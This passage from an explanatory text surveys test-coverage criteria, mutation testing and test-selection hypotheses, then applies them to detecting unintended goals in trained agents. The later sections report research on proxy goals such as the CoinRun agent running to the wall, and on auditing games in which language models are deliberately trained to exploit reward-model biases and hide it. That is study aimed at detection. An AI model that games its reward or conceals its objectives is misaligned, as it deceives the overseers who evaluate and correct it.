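Across suites of different sizes, the correlation between statement coverage and the share of all mutants detected was between 0.81 and 0.95 in the five systems. But larger suites tend both to cover more code and to find more faults. Among suites of equal size, the correlation was always lower, and generally low to moderate. For Joda Time, a date and time library, it dropped from at least 0.80 to essentially zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and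 0.85, depending on suite size, which is still high enough to be useful.

Inozemtseva and Holmes also used a score that counted only mutants in code the suite had executed, to measure how thoroughly it tested that code. For the database system HSQLDB, coverage had a correlation of −0.35 with this score even before they controlled for suite size, so suites with higher coverage tended to detect a smaller share of the mutants in the code they ran. Stricter forms of coverage did not help, because decision coverage and a close relative of MC/DC ranked the suites in nearly the same order as statement coverage, with τ above 0.9 between each pair. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding parts of a program that need more tests, but is a poor target. Their suites rarely reached very high coverage, so the study could have missed a relationship that appears only near 100%.

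*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (Gopinath et al., 2014), presented at the same conference, reached a conclusion more favourable to coverage. It compared whole test suites from some 250 Java projects instead of many subsets of one project's suite. Statement coverage best predicted how many mutants a suite detected, and adding the suite's size to the model did not improve the prediction.

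Researchers from both sides, including Gopinath and Holmes, later worked together on a reanalysis, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen et al., 2020). They argued that fixing the size of random suites is the wrong way to control for size. Developers write tests to exercise a new feature, reproduce a bug or raise coverage, and the size of the suite is a result of those decisions. Size and coverage are also so closely linked that holding one fixed necessarily weakens the correlation between the other and fault detection. If size determined coverage exactly, suites of equal size would all have the same coverage, and its correlation with fault detection could not be calculated.

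They also found a statistical problem in studies that record only whether each suite finds one particular fault. If a share p of the suites finds it, the correlation with a normally distributed adequacy score cannot exceed

r<sub>max</sub> = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p)),

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The maximum is about 0.8 when half the suites find the fault and only 0.58 when 10% or 90% do. For one real fault, 23 of the 6,068 available tests detected it. A random suite containing 10% of the tests would find the fault with probability 0.91, so the correlation could be at most 0.56, however good the adequacy score was. This objection applies less directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of many mutants that each suite detected.

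Chen and colleagues then ran a more realistic comparison on 231 real faults. They built each test set by adding a test only if it increased coverage, repeated this 100 times for each fault, and compared the results with random test sets of the same size. On average, choosing tests for coverage found more faults than choosing at random. It was also at least as good as choosing tests to detect mutants, until no additional test could increase coverage. Switching to choosing tests that detect mutants at that point gave the best results.

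The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether coverage helps testers choose good tests, and the 2020 results suggest it does. Neither side found that high coverage shows a program has no faults. Chen and colleagues took test sets that could detect a fault and removed tests without lowering coverage, and many of the smaller sets could no longer detect the fault.

### From statements to neurons

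Code coverage is almost useless for a neural network because its code typically performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, whatever the parameters are. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that for most of the networks they tested, a single random input executed 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

A neuron is a small computing unit that combines the numbers it receives into one output and passes it on. Pei and colleagues count a neuron as activated if its output is above a threshold t chosen by the tester. If N is the set of neurons, T is the test set and out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x, then neuron coverage is

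NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|.

In one simplified illustration, a picture of a red car activates five of a network's eight neurons, giving a neuron coverage of 0.625. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as a variant of statement coverage and counts only neurons in the hidden layers, between the input and the output.

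Pei and colleagues' testing tool, DeepXplore, searches for inputs that increase neuron coverage and make similar networks give different outputs. It starts with an input that all the networks classify the same way and repeatedly adjusts it along the gradient, the direction that raises the combined objective fastest. If the outputs come to differ, at least one network is probably wrong, so nobody needs to label the input. DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks for tasks such as recognising images, steering cars and detecting malware. One steering network correctly turned left at a bend but turned right, into the guardrail, when the same image was slightly darker.

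The tool was also searching directly for disagreement, so these results do not show that neuron coverage found the errors. Pei and colleagues warned that high neuron coverage alone may not produce many errors.

Full neuron coverage can also be easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100% of the neurons, and reports that testing can still find more errors after coverage is complete. A program statement either runs or does not, but a neuron counts as covered only when its activation passes a threshold that someone has to choose. A higher threshold makes neurons harder to cover, so the score depends heavily on that choice.

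Other researchers responded by dividing each neuron's output more finely. The family of criteria known as DeepGauge records the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data. Its main criterion, k-multisection neuron coverage, divides that range into k equal sections and measures how many of them the tests reach:

KMNC(T) = (total number of sections reached, over all neurons) / (k|N|).

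For example, suppose a neuron's outputs in training ranged from 0 to 10 and the tests produce 1, 1.5 and 9. With a threshold of 0, ordinary neuron coverage counts the neuron as covered. With five sections, the tests have reached only the first and the last, so this neuron contributes 2/5. Three related criteria count other events:

- **Neuron boundary coverage** counts the regions below and above each neuron's training range that the tests reach, divided by 2|N|.
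- **Strong neuron activation coverage** counts only the regions above the range, divided by |N|.
- **Top-k neuron coverage** counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer on at least one test, divided by |N|.

Surprise adequacy takes a different approach and measures how unusual an input is for the network compared with the training data. Let a(x) be the list of neuron outputs in some layer for input x, let μ be the average of these lists over the training data, and let K be their covariance matrix, which records how the outputs vary together. One version uses the Mahalanobis distance, a distance that allows for the usual spread of the data:

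S(x) = √((a(x) − μ)<sup>T</sup> K<sup>−1</sup> (a(x) − μ)).

For a layer with one neuron, this is just the number of standard deviations from the average. If the neuron's training outputs averaged 4 with a standard deviation of 2, an input that produced 10 would have a surprise of 3. To turn this into a coverage measure, the tester chooses an upper limit U, divides the range from 0 to U into m equal buckets, and calculates

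SC(T) = (number of buckets containing S(x) for some x ∈ T) / m.

A test set scores well if it includes inputs at many different levels of surprise, from the familiar to the strange.

### Evidence against neuron coverage

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether raising neuron coverage improves a test suite. To generate suites with higher coverage, they modified two established adversarial attacks, algorithms that alter an input so that a network gets it wrong. They added a term to each attack's objective that rewarded activating more varied neurons. They judged the suites by how many defects each suite found, how natural the inputs looked, and how evenly the network's answers were spread across the possible classes.

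Harel-Canada and colleagues found that, in most of their configurations, test suites with higher coverage found fewer defects, had less natural inputs, and led the network to favour some classes more strongly. This is stronger evidence against using coverage as a target than a weak correlation would be, because they raised coverage deliberately, as a tester with that target would. However, they raised it through adversarial attacks, so the result may not hold for suites that people assemble from natural inputs.

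*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the earlier successes. When a criterion divides a network's possible activations into many small regions, adversarial examples exist throughout those regions, while natural inputs are very sparse. A search designed to cause errors can therefore find them almost anywhere, and if coverage rises during the search, the errors are mistakenly attributed to coverage. The paper is short and describes its experiments as preliminary, but its explanation fits DeepXplore, which searched for disagreement and coverage together.

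Researchers are still debating what a coverage measure for neural networks should be. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still justifies neuron coverage by analogy with code, where running more statements makes finding a problem more likely. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, reviewed a newer criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), whose designers wanted to avoid thresholds. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its output over the tests. For a layer, it is the mean absolute value of the entries in the covariance matrix.

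Kim and colleagues show that the NLC score can fall when the tester adds tests. Two tests that give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding two more, with outputs of +5 and −5, reduces the variance to 62.5, although the larger test set includes everything in the smaller one. NLC's designers had proposed updating the score only when it rises, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. Running the ±5 tests first gives a final score of 62.5, and running them last gives 100. In experiments on real networks, the order changed the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so it gives a tester no stopping point.

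Kim and colleagues also dispute the common practice of judging a coverage criterion by whether it gives higher scores to sets of adversarial examples. A test set of only unusual inputs might find many faults and still cover little of what the network normally does. They argue that coverage and the ability to reveal faults are different properties, and that a good test set needs ordinary inputs as well as extreme ones.

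Most of this evidence comes from networks that classify single inputs. An agent runs its network at every step, and a language model runs its network for each word fragment it produces, so one episode or long answer contains hundreds of separate activations. A tester who counted them all could reach high neuron coverage after very few tests.

### Two goals in the same neurons

Even if these technical problems were solved and neuron coverage worked as well as statement coverage, it would still not show whether an agent had an unintended goal. A very small version of CoinRun, the game in which the agent was supposed to reach a coin, shows why.

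An agent starts in the middle of a corridor and can go left or right. Its network has two hidden neurons. The first outputs 1 if the coin is to the agent's right and 0 otherwise, and the second does the same for the end wall. The network goes right if

w<sub>1</sub>h<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>h<sub>2</sub> > 0.5

and left otherwise, where h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> are the outputs of the two neurons. With the weights (1, 0), the agent heads for the coin. With the weights (0, 1), it heads for the wall.

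In training, the coin is always next to the wall on the right. A single training level activates both neurons, so one test gives 100% neuron coverage. Both agents go right and collect the coin in that test. If the tester then moves the coin to the left, the first agent goes left towards it, but the second still goes right.

The two agents have identical hidden neurons, which produce the same outputs for any input. Neuron coverage, its finer variants and surprise coverage are all calculated from these outputs, so they give both agents the same score on every set of inputs. The agents' goals differ because of the weights that connect the hidden neurons to the action, and those weights are used in every decision.

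Even if testers counted goals as the elements to be covered, complete coverage could miss an unintended goal. Every training level exercises both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the wall, so coverage would be complete, but nobody would notice anything wrong because both goals lead to the same action. The tester needs a situation in which they lead to different actions.

MC/DC's requirement that tests change one condition while holding the others fixed is useful here. In the corridor, that means including a level that moves the coin without moving the wall. Covering all four combinations of the two neurons' outputs would also require such a level.

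Covering every on–off combination of every pair of neurons would be hard in a large network. One of the image classifiers that Pei and colleagues tested has 14,888 neurons, which form about 111 million pairs with four combinations each. Some combinations may be impossible, and others may occur only on meaningless inputs. Pei and colleagues also point out that a neuron does not always correspond to a particular object or property. In a real agent, "the coin is to the right" might be spread across many neurons, so that no pair of them distinguishes the coin from the wall.

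Surprise adequacy could help in a different way. During training, the toy network's wall neuron is never active while its coin neuron is inactive, so a surprise measure could flag a level with the coin on the left as unusual. But the tester would first need to create that level, or have a way to generate levels that could move the coin.

### Covering situations

The alternative is to cover the situations that an agent might face. The tester lists some dimensions along which situations vary, divides each dimension into a few values, and counts the combinations that appear in the tests. If dimension i has v<sub>i</sub> values, then

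situation coverage = (number of combinations tested) / (v<sub>1</sub> × v<sub>2</sub> × … × v<sub>k</sub>).

In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl argue that measures that do not depend on a network's structure give more assurance when testers combine them with structural ones. They also note that structural measures are burdensome when developers keep retraining a model. A list of situations avoids this problem because it still applies after retraining changes what the neurons do.

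For CoinRun, a tester might choose four kinds of obstacle, five numbers of enemies, six backgrounds and five level lengths, which gives 600 combinations. The original training generator could provide a level for each combination. Testing on all 600 levels would give 100% situation coverage, but the agent that runs to the end wall would still collect the coin in nearly all of them.

Suppose the tester also includes the coin's position, divided into ten bands from left to right. There are now 6,000 combinations, and the coin is outside the last band in 5,400 of them. A tester who covers even a small random sample of the combinations is almost certain to see the agent run past the coin. Adding this one dimension is more likely to reveal the problem than testing thousands of additional levels that vary only along the original four.

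Testers can partly address the rapid growth in combinations by requiring only that every pair of values from two different dimensions occur together in some test. Twenty dimensions of five values each produce about 95 trillion combinations but only 4,750 such pairs, and each test covers 190 of them. Covering every pair would be enough to expose a proxy goal that differs from the intended goal whenever two listed features take a particular pair of values. It might miss one that differs only when three or more features take particular values together.

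Choosing the dimensions is harder than covering them, and the experiments described earlier each needed a different one. For the agent that collected useless keys, the relevant dimension was the ratio of keys to chests. For the agent that followed a partner between coloured spheres, it was whether the partner knew the right order, which is not a property of the level. For the language model that Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues built, it was a label attached to the question. An evaluator who left out the relevant dimension would, like the courier's tester, have had full coverage without testing the case that mattered.

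Software can also learn the dimensions from data. Kim and colleagues' method, input domain coverage, trains a second network to summarise each input as a short list of numbers, then checks which combinations of those numbers the tests include. They report that its scores correlate strongly with fault detection. But if the coin is beside the wall in every training level, training a network to summarise those levels puts little pressure on it to record the two positions separately. The learned dimensions could then leave out this distinction as well.

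Testers can look for dimensions more systematically by asking what never changed during training. In CoinRun, the coin was always beside the wall and always looked the same, and the agent always started on the left. Each of these constants could support a different proxy goal, though most probably don't. A tester can vary them one at a time, starting with those most closely tied to the reward, but must first recognise them as constants. For a game, testers can find many of the constants in the code that generates the levels, but evaluators of an agent trained on text from millions of sources have no comparable code to read.

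## Assumptions that let a finite test set suffice

A test set can fully satisfy every coverage criterion and still guarantee nothing about untested inputs. To conclude from passed tests that a program is correct, the tester must also assume something about how the program could be wrong. In *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications*, Bernot made such assumptions an explicit part of every test, so others can see how much of the conclusion depends on them.

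### Hypotheses about the program

In Bernot's theory, which came out of joint research with Marie-Claude Gaudel and Bruno Marre, a test consists of a set of hypotheses H about the program, a test set T and an oracle. The tester should choose them so that

> H + success of T ⇔ correctness.

This means that a program is correct if and only if it satisfies the hypotheses and passes the tests. If a program passes but later turns out to be wrong, at least one of the hypotheses was false.

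Stronger hypotheses allow smaller test sets. At one extreme, which Bernot calls the "lazy example", the tester assumes the program is correct and uses an empty test set. Passing the tests is then equivalent to being correct, but only because the tester has assumed correctness. At the other extreme, the tester assumes almost nothing and tries every input. Even then some hypotheses remain, such as that the program accepts only the inputs the specification describes. Bernot remarks that more than half of the factorial programs that people have "proved" correct accept negative numbers and run forever on them.

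Most practical testing falls between these extremes and relies on two kinds of hypothesis. Let φ(v) mean that the program meets requirement φ on input v.

- The **uniformity hypothesis**, which Bougé also used, is that if φ(v) holds for one v in a subdomain U, it holds for every v in U.
- The **regularity hypothesis** of level k is that if φ(v) holds for every v of size at most k, it holds for every v of any size.

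Regularity deals with inputs that can grow without limit.

Suppose a program inserts a number into a list, in front of the first number that is at least as large. The list can have any length, so the tester assumes that if insertion works for lists of up to three numbers, it works for longer ones. There are still infinitely many possible numbers, so the tester also assumes that only their relative order matters. Ignoring ties, three listed numbers and the number to be inserted have 4! = 24 possible relative orders, so one test for each order is enough for lists of that length.

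Bernot concedes that both hypotheses may seem unreasonable, but argues that testers rely on them anyway and should say so. An insertion program that stored only the first 100 numbers would pass all 24 tests. It would also violate the regularity hypothesis, so a reader who knew about the storage limit could cite that violation when objecting to the tester's conclusion.

### A known, finite set of programs

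The simplest useful assumption is that the program belongs to a known, finite set. Martin (1976) proved that a finite test set is enough under this assumption, in *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification*, a Virginia Tech technical report.

Let the set S contain both the program under test, s, and a correct program, t. For every program in S that is not equivalent to s, pick one input on which it differs from s. This gives at most |S| − 1 inputs. If s gives the right answer on all of them, it agrees with t on all of them, so t must be equivalent to s, and s is correct. One test was conclusive for the tester who knew that the only possible mistake was to square a number instead of doubling it, because the set then contained only two programs.

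Martin also proved that the expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the size of S. A logarithm is plausible because one test can rule out many programs. If every test ruled out half of the remaining candidates, 20 tests would be enough for a million programs. But the bound is on the average, and some programs need many more tests. Suppose S contains a correct doubling program and 999,999 others, each wrong on exactly one input, with no two wrong on the same input. Proving that the correct program is correct takes 999,999 tests, because each test can rule out at most one faulty program.

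Tests that cover the program's structure cannot replace tests chosen this way. A companion report, Martin's *Program Testing and Conditional Correctness* (1976), defines a weaker form of correctness that testing can in principle establish. It shows that running every path through a program does not establish even this weaker form, and that many of the tests are redundant.

### A limited number of states

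Programs whose output depends on earlier inputs are harder to test, because the same input can produce different outputs at different times. Bernot gives the example of a faulty program for a stack, a pile of numbers in which "push" puts a number on top, "pop" removes the top number and "top" reads it. The program also keeps a hidden count of the pushes since the last pop. When that count is 1, "top" returns the height of the stack instead of the top number.

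Suppose a tester pushes 1 onto an empty stack, then builds a second stack by pushing 1, pushing 2 and popping. The two stacks should be identical. The tester compares their heights, then reads and removes the numbers one at a time, and everything matches. But if the tester had instead pushed 0 onto each stack and read the top, the first would have returned 0 and the second 2. The tester had assumed that stacks with the same height and contents behave the same from then on. That is true of correct stacks, but the test was meant to establish whether this program implements a stack correctly.

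*Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) gives a test set that proves correctness if the tester can put an upper bound on the number of hidden states. A finite-state machine is always in one of a finite number of states, and its current state and the next input determine its output and its next state. Chow's example is a program that reads characters and prints only the comments, which begin with /\* and end with \*/. The program has four states: waiting for a slash, having just read a slash, being inside a comment, and having just read a star inside a comment. It distinguishes three inputs: a slash, a star and any other character.

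Chow compared a known machine, the design under test, with an unknown one, the correct version. The known machine has n states and k possible inputs. The tester estimates that the unknown machine has at most m states, where m is at least n, and proceeds as follows:

1. Find a set P of input sequences that, starting from the initial state, together take the known machine through all of its nk transitions. One sequence for each transition, plus the empty sequence, is enough.
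2. Find a set W of input sequences such that any two states of the known machine respond differently to at least one of them. This takes at most n − 1 sequences.
3. Run every sequence in P, followed by every possible string of 0 to m − n further inputs, followed by every sequence in W.

Chow proved that if the two machines give the same outputs on these sequences, they give the same outputs on every sequence, however long. If the correct version exists only as an informal description, a person has to work out the right outputs. The theorem also applies when the machine that describes the correct behaviour is known and the program under test is unknown.

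The sequences in P check each transition's output, and those in W check that the transition led to a state that behaves as it should. If the unknown machine has extra states, two of them might respond to W the same way but behave differently later. Chow showed that at most m − n further inputs are needed before W exposes the difference, which is why step 3 includes them.

For the comment printer, a slash and a star are enough to tell all four states apart. If m = 4, the 13 sequences in P and the two in W give 26 tests. For any machine, the number of test sequences is at most

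n²k<sup>m−n+1</sup>,

because P contributes a factor of about nk, the extra inputs about k<sup>m−n</sup>, and W less than n. With n = 4 and k = 3, the bound is 48 sequences if m = 4 and 3,888 if m = 8. If m = 20, it is more than two billion.

This rapid growth is unavoidable. A faulty comment printer with four extra states could behave correctly until it had received one particular run of four characters, and then fail on one particular fifth character. There are 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 strings of five characters, and a tester has to include all of them to rule out such a fault.

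The guarantee therefore depends on m, which Chow described as a matter of human judgement. Chow tried the method with pencil and paper on three systems, assuming each time that m = n. It revealed eight errors in a graphics command language, and in a process-control system it revealed one error that tests of every branch could have missed. But because m was set equal to n, the guarantee did not cover errors whose correction required more states than the design had.

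### A near miss of a correct program

Most programs are too complicated for a tester to list the alternatives or count the states. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) relied instead on the fact that programmers usually know what they are trying to write. The competent programmer hypothesis is that either the program being tested or some program close to it is correct.

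Suppose P passes every test in a set T, and every program in Φ that is not equivalent to P differs from it on at least one input in T. Then either P is correct or no program in Φ is. If some program Q in Φ is correct, P and Q give the same right answer on every test, so Q must be equivalent to P and P is correct too. The tests alone don't rule out the possibility that no program in Φ is correct, but the competent programmer hypothesis does.

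Budd and colleagues also note that an automatic method for generating such a test set would decide whether P is equivalent to any given program in Φ, because the two are equivalent exactly when their outputs agree on every test. No algorithm can decide equivalence for programs in general, so the method can work only for suitable choices of Φ. Conversely, a tester can generate the test set if Φ is finite, the programs always finish, and equivalence is decidable. The tester discards the programs equivalent to P, then tries inputs one by one until each remaining program has differed from P at least once.

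Budd and Dana Angluin studied this link between test data and equivalence in 1982, using two notions of correctness. Bergadano and Gunetti (1996) describe one, in which the specification is a program and testing uses examples to gather evidence that the specification and the tested program are equivalent. The other is correctness relative to a neighbourhood, the set Φ.

### Mutation testing

In practice, testers approximate Φ by making one small change to the program at a time. Each changed copy is a mutant, and a test detects it if the mutant's output differs from the original's. Some mutants are equivalent to the original, so no test can detect them. The mutation score is

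(number of mutants detected) / (number of mutants not equivalent to the original).

Here are seven mutants of the courier's function from the previous section, with the results of its five tests, A to E.

| Original code | Mutant | Detected by |
|---|---|---|
| weight > 20 | weight >= 20 | no test |
| distance > 100 | distance >= 100 | no test |
| distance > 100 | distance > 1000 | C |
| or | and | A, C and D |
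| fee + 10 | fee - 10 | A, C and D |
| fee / 2 | fee * 2 | A and E |
| fee + 10 | 5 + 10 | no test (equivalent) |

The last mutant is equivalent because the fee is always £5 when the program reaches that line. The tests detect four of the other six, so their score is about 0.67, although they satisfy nearly all the structural criteria described earlier. A new test with a non-member's 20 kg parcel going 10 km detects the first mutant, which charges £15 instead of £5. Another with a 10 kg parcel going exactly 100 km detects the second and raises the score to 1.

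Suppose the programmer had typed "weight >= 20" by mistake. The correct line, "weight > 20", would then be one of the mutants. To detect that mutant, the tester would have to try a 20 kg parcel, and would discover when checking the answer that the program charged too much. This works even if the tester never suspected the error, as long as the mutants include the right kind of change.

None of these small changes, however, makes the function refuse parcels over 50 kg, as the forgotten rule requires, so the correct program is not in the neighbourhood. The tests could therefore score 1 even though the function is wrong.

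Real mistakes can also involve several changes, and there are too many combinations to try. A program with 1,000 single-change mutants has about 500,000 mutants with two changes. Testers therefore assume that tests that uncover simple errors will often uncover much more complex ones too. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) called this the coupling effect.

Budd and colleagues proved that the coupling effect always holds for some very restricted kinds of program. One is the decision table, a list of rules that each give the actions to take when certain conditions match. Each rule marks every condition as yes, no or "don't care", and a mutant changes one "don't care" to yes or no. A table with 20 conditions and 10 rules has at most 400 such mutants, compared with about a million combinations of conditions. Tests that exercise every rule and detect every non-equivalent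 mutant also distinguish the table from every other table with the same conditions and actions.

The proof requires every rule to have a different set of actions. Budd and colleagues give two tables that violate this requirement. The tables agree on eight inputs, which are enough to detect every mutant of the first table, but differ on another input. Without the requirement, then, a perfect mutation score doesn't prove that a table is correct.

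### Whether real faults resemble mutants

For ordinary programming languages, the evidence for the coupling effect is experimental. Budd and colleagues gave an expert 11 programs with 25 known errors and asked him to "beat the system" by finding tests that detected all the mutants without exposing the errors. They judged that any tests that detected all the mutants would also expose 20 of the errors, while tests that covered every branch would be certain to expose only eight. This was a hard test of the method because the expert knew the errors. But the developers of the mutation system ran the experiment themselves, on a small number of well-known programs.

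*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) reports a much larger study of 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. The study generated 230,000 mutants and compared test suites that differed by one test, which exposed the real fault. For 73% of the faults, adding that test also increased the number of mutants detected. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger kinds of mutation. The remaining 17% were not coupled to mutants, including faults that developers could fix only by changing an algorithm or deleting code.

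The 73% is encouraging, but the study got it by starting with tests that exposed the faults and checking whether they also detected extra mutants. A tester who set out to detect the same mutants might use different tests that miss the faults, so the 73% is not the probability that a tester with a perfect mutation score will find a given fault. Just and colleagues also found that suites that detected more mutants tended to detect more real faults, even after allowing for coverage, and that mutant detection was more strongly related to real fault detection than statement coverage was.

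*How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults by which tests failed and why. Only 9.92% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault. This is consistent with the 73%, because a fault can be coupled to mutants even if only a few resemble it, but it means most mutants have little in common with the mistakes developers made.

A test suite's score on planted faults also depends on how researchers create the faults. Andrews (2005) found that automatically generated mutants behaved much like real faults, whereas faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect. The score can therefore understate as well as overstate how well the suite detects real faults.

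### The same assumptions for a trained agent

A very small agent can satisfy the finite-set hypothesis. The corridor agent from the previous section goes right if w<sub>1</sub>h<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>h<sub>2</sub> > 0.5, where h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> indicate whether the coin and the end wall are on its right. There are infinitely many possible weights but only seven possible behaviours. If neither object is on the right, the agent always goes left. In each of the other three situations it could go either way, which gives eight combinations. One of these is impossible, because an agent that goes right for the coin alone and for the wall alone must also go right for both together.

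Three tests, one for each of those situations, therefore identify the behaviour completely. If the agent heads for the coin in all three, we know without inspecting its weights that it does so in every situation this corridor allows. But training included only the situation with both objects on the right, and four of the seven behaviours pass the test for that situation. One heads for the coin, one heads for the wall, one goes right if either object is on the right, and one goes right only if both are.

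In principle, the same argument applies to a large network, because a computer stores each parameter with limited precision, which makes the number of possible settings finite. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2<sup>16,000,000,000</sup> possible settings, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 16 billion. Running 16 billion tests at 1,000 per second would take about six months, so Martin's bound is not absurdly large even here.

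Choosing the tests is a bigger obstacle than their number, though. The tester would have to find inputs that separate the trained network from every other setting of the parameters that behaves differently, which was easy in the corridor because there were only four situations. Martin's bound is also an average, and a large set of networks may include many that differ from the trained one only in a few rare situations. Finally, the proof assumes that at least one setting of the parameters gives an agent with exactly the intended goal, and the tester needs an oracle that can recognise that agent's behaviour.

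Chow's hypothesis is even less useful. An agent without memory has only one state, so the formula reduces to k tests, one for each possible observation. If each observation is a 64 by 64 pixel image with 256 levels for each of three colours, k is about 10<sup>29,592</sup>. An agent with a memory of 256 32-bit numbers can have up to 2<sup>8,192</sup> states. It may use far fewer, but the tester has to justify a limit m, which appears in the exponent of the formula. With three inputs and a four-state model of correct behaviour, allowing for 100 extra states raises the bound to about 2.5 × 10<sup>49</sup> sequences.

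The competent programmer hypothesis has no direct counterpart for trained agents, because no programmer wrote the policy to express the intended goal. Researchers could still define a neighbourhood by making small changes to the weights, but the distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to how much the resulting goals differ. In the corridor, changing the weights from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) makes the agent head for the wall instead of the coin in every situation, while (1, 0) and (100, 0) are far apart but give the same behaviour.

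Software has a milder version of this problem. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults* points out that mutation testers choose changes by their effect on the program's text, not their meaning, and assume that the resulting behaviour is coupled to real faults. Researchers can compare that assumption with faults from years of software development. With weights, they lack even a reason to expect it to hold, since a training algorithm does not make the kind of slips a programmer makes when typing.

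Training does bring the policy close to the intended one in a different sense, because it selects for agreement on the training data. A developer could reasonably assume that some policy with nearly the same behaviour in training has the intended goal. This was true of the CoinRun agent, because a policy that collected the coin wherever it was would have behaved almost identically on the training levels. But the policies that behave nearly the same in training also include the one that runs to the end wall, and any other that differs only outside training. To distinguish the agent from all of them, the tester has to find situations that training left out.

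### What a training setup tends to produce

The most promising replacement is a hypothesis about which policies a particular training setup tends to produce. Training has inductive biases towards some of the policies that agree on the training data, so most of them might never arise in practice. If developers could describe the ones that do, the set might be small enough to test.

Brown and Young's maze agents, for example, mostly chose between two objects as if they had a fixed ranking. Suppose an agent always follows such a ranking of ten objects, one of which is a coin. There are 3,628,800 possible rankings, but nine tests, each offering the coin and one other object, are enough to show whether the coin is at the top. If the agent chooses the coin in all nine, it will also choose the coin over any of the other nine objects in every untested environment.

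Here too, the conclusion depends mostly on the hypothesis, which was only approximately true because the ranking was wrong about one time in ten. Nine passed tests would be good evidence about such an agent's preferences, but would not prove that it always preferred the coin. The hypothesis also covers only preferences between listed objects, so it would not cover an agent that followed a partner or one that chose the coin only against certain backgrounds.

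Testers could add such compound goals to the list, but they would soon have too many combinations to test and would need to assume something like the coupling effect. That assumption can fail even in the corridor. Suppose a tester suspects only that the agent heads for the wall, and puts the coin on the left and the wall on the right. An agent that heads for the wall goes right and fails. An agent that goes right only when both objects are on the right goes left, collects the coin and passes, but it would miss the coin if the tester swapped the two objects.

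Developers can test a hypothesis about a training setup by training many agents the same way and examining each one thoroughly. Brown and Young did this with 108 small agents, but training 108 copies of a large language model would be extremely expensive. A hypothesis that held for small agents might fail for larger ones, which can represent more complicated policies.

Just and colleagues could measure the coupling effect because software projects keep records of their real faults and the tests that expose them. A similar study of agents would need a large collection of unintended goals that arose in ordinary training, along with situations that reveal each one. The clearest known examples are few and come mainly from small games, so researchers also train unintended goals into models on purpose, as mutation testers plant faults in programs.

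## Planted goals as a measure of detection methods

Researchers who train an unintended goal into a model on purpose know what an audit of that model should find, so they can score auditors on whether they find it. They call such a model a model organism, after the animals biologists study in labs. In an auditing game, one team plants a goal in a model, and another team investigates without knowing what the goal is. The share of planted goals that an auditor finds is a detection score, the counterpart of a test set's mutation score.

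A mutation score describes how well the tests work on the program that the tester wants to judge, but a detection score usually comes from one group of models, and developers then use it to judge an audit of another.

### The reward-model game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The goal they planted in a language model was to get high scores by exploiting the biases of a reward model, a second network that developers often use in place of a person to score answers during training. They trained the language model on synthetic documents describing such biases, including a supposed preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained it to exploit the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

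Four teams investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and examined the network with sparse autoencoders, which break its activations (the numbers it computes internally) into features that people can often interpret. According to a summary by the United Nations University, auditors traced unusual activations to the exploitation of biases and linked the model's outputs to particular training data.

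The result suggests that access to weights and data matters a lot, but only one team worked without it, and that team might have failed for other reasons. The training data was also unusually helpful, because it contained documents about the biases the model had learned to exploit.

### Automated auditors

A human team can play each game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three AI agents that can play repeatedly. One of them, the investigator, used conversation, the training data and tools that read the network's internals, and won the reward-model game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, but running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

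A second agent received a description of a behaviour and wrote a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third held hundreds of conversations with each model and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. The gap between 13% and 88% is largely due to the different tasks, since testing for a behaviour already described is much easier than discovering one.

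Anthropic used the reward-model game both to develop the investigator and to test it, so its score there may be higher than it would be on an unfamiliar game. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a newer tool that translates a network's activations into ordinary text. According to Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (2026), auditors with this tool won an auditing game only 12–15% of the time, though that was four to five times as often as the baselines.

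### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

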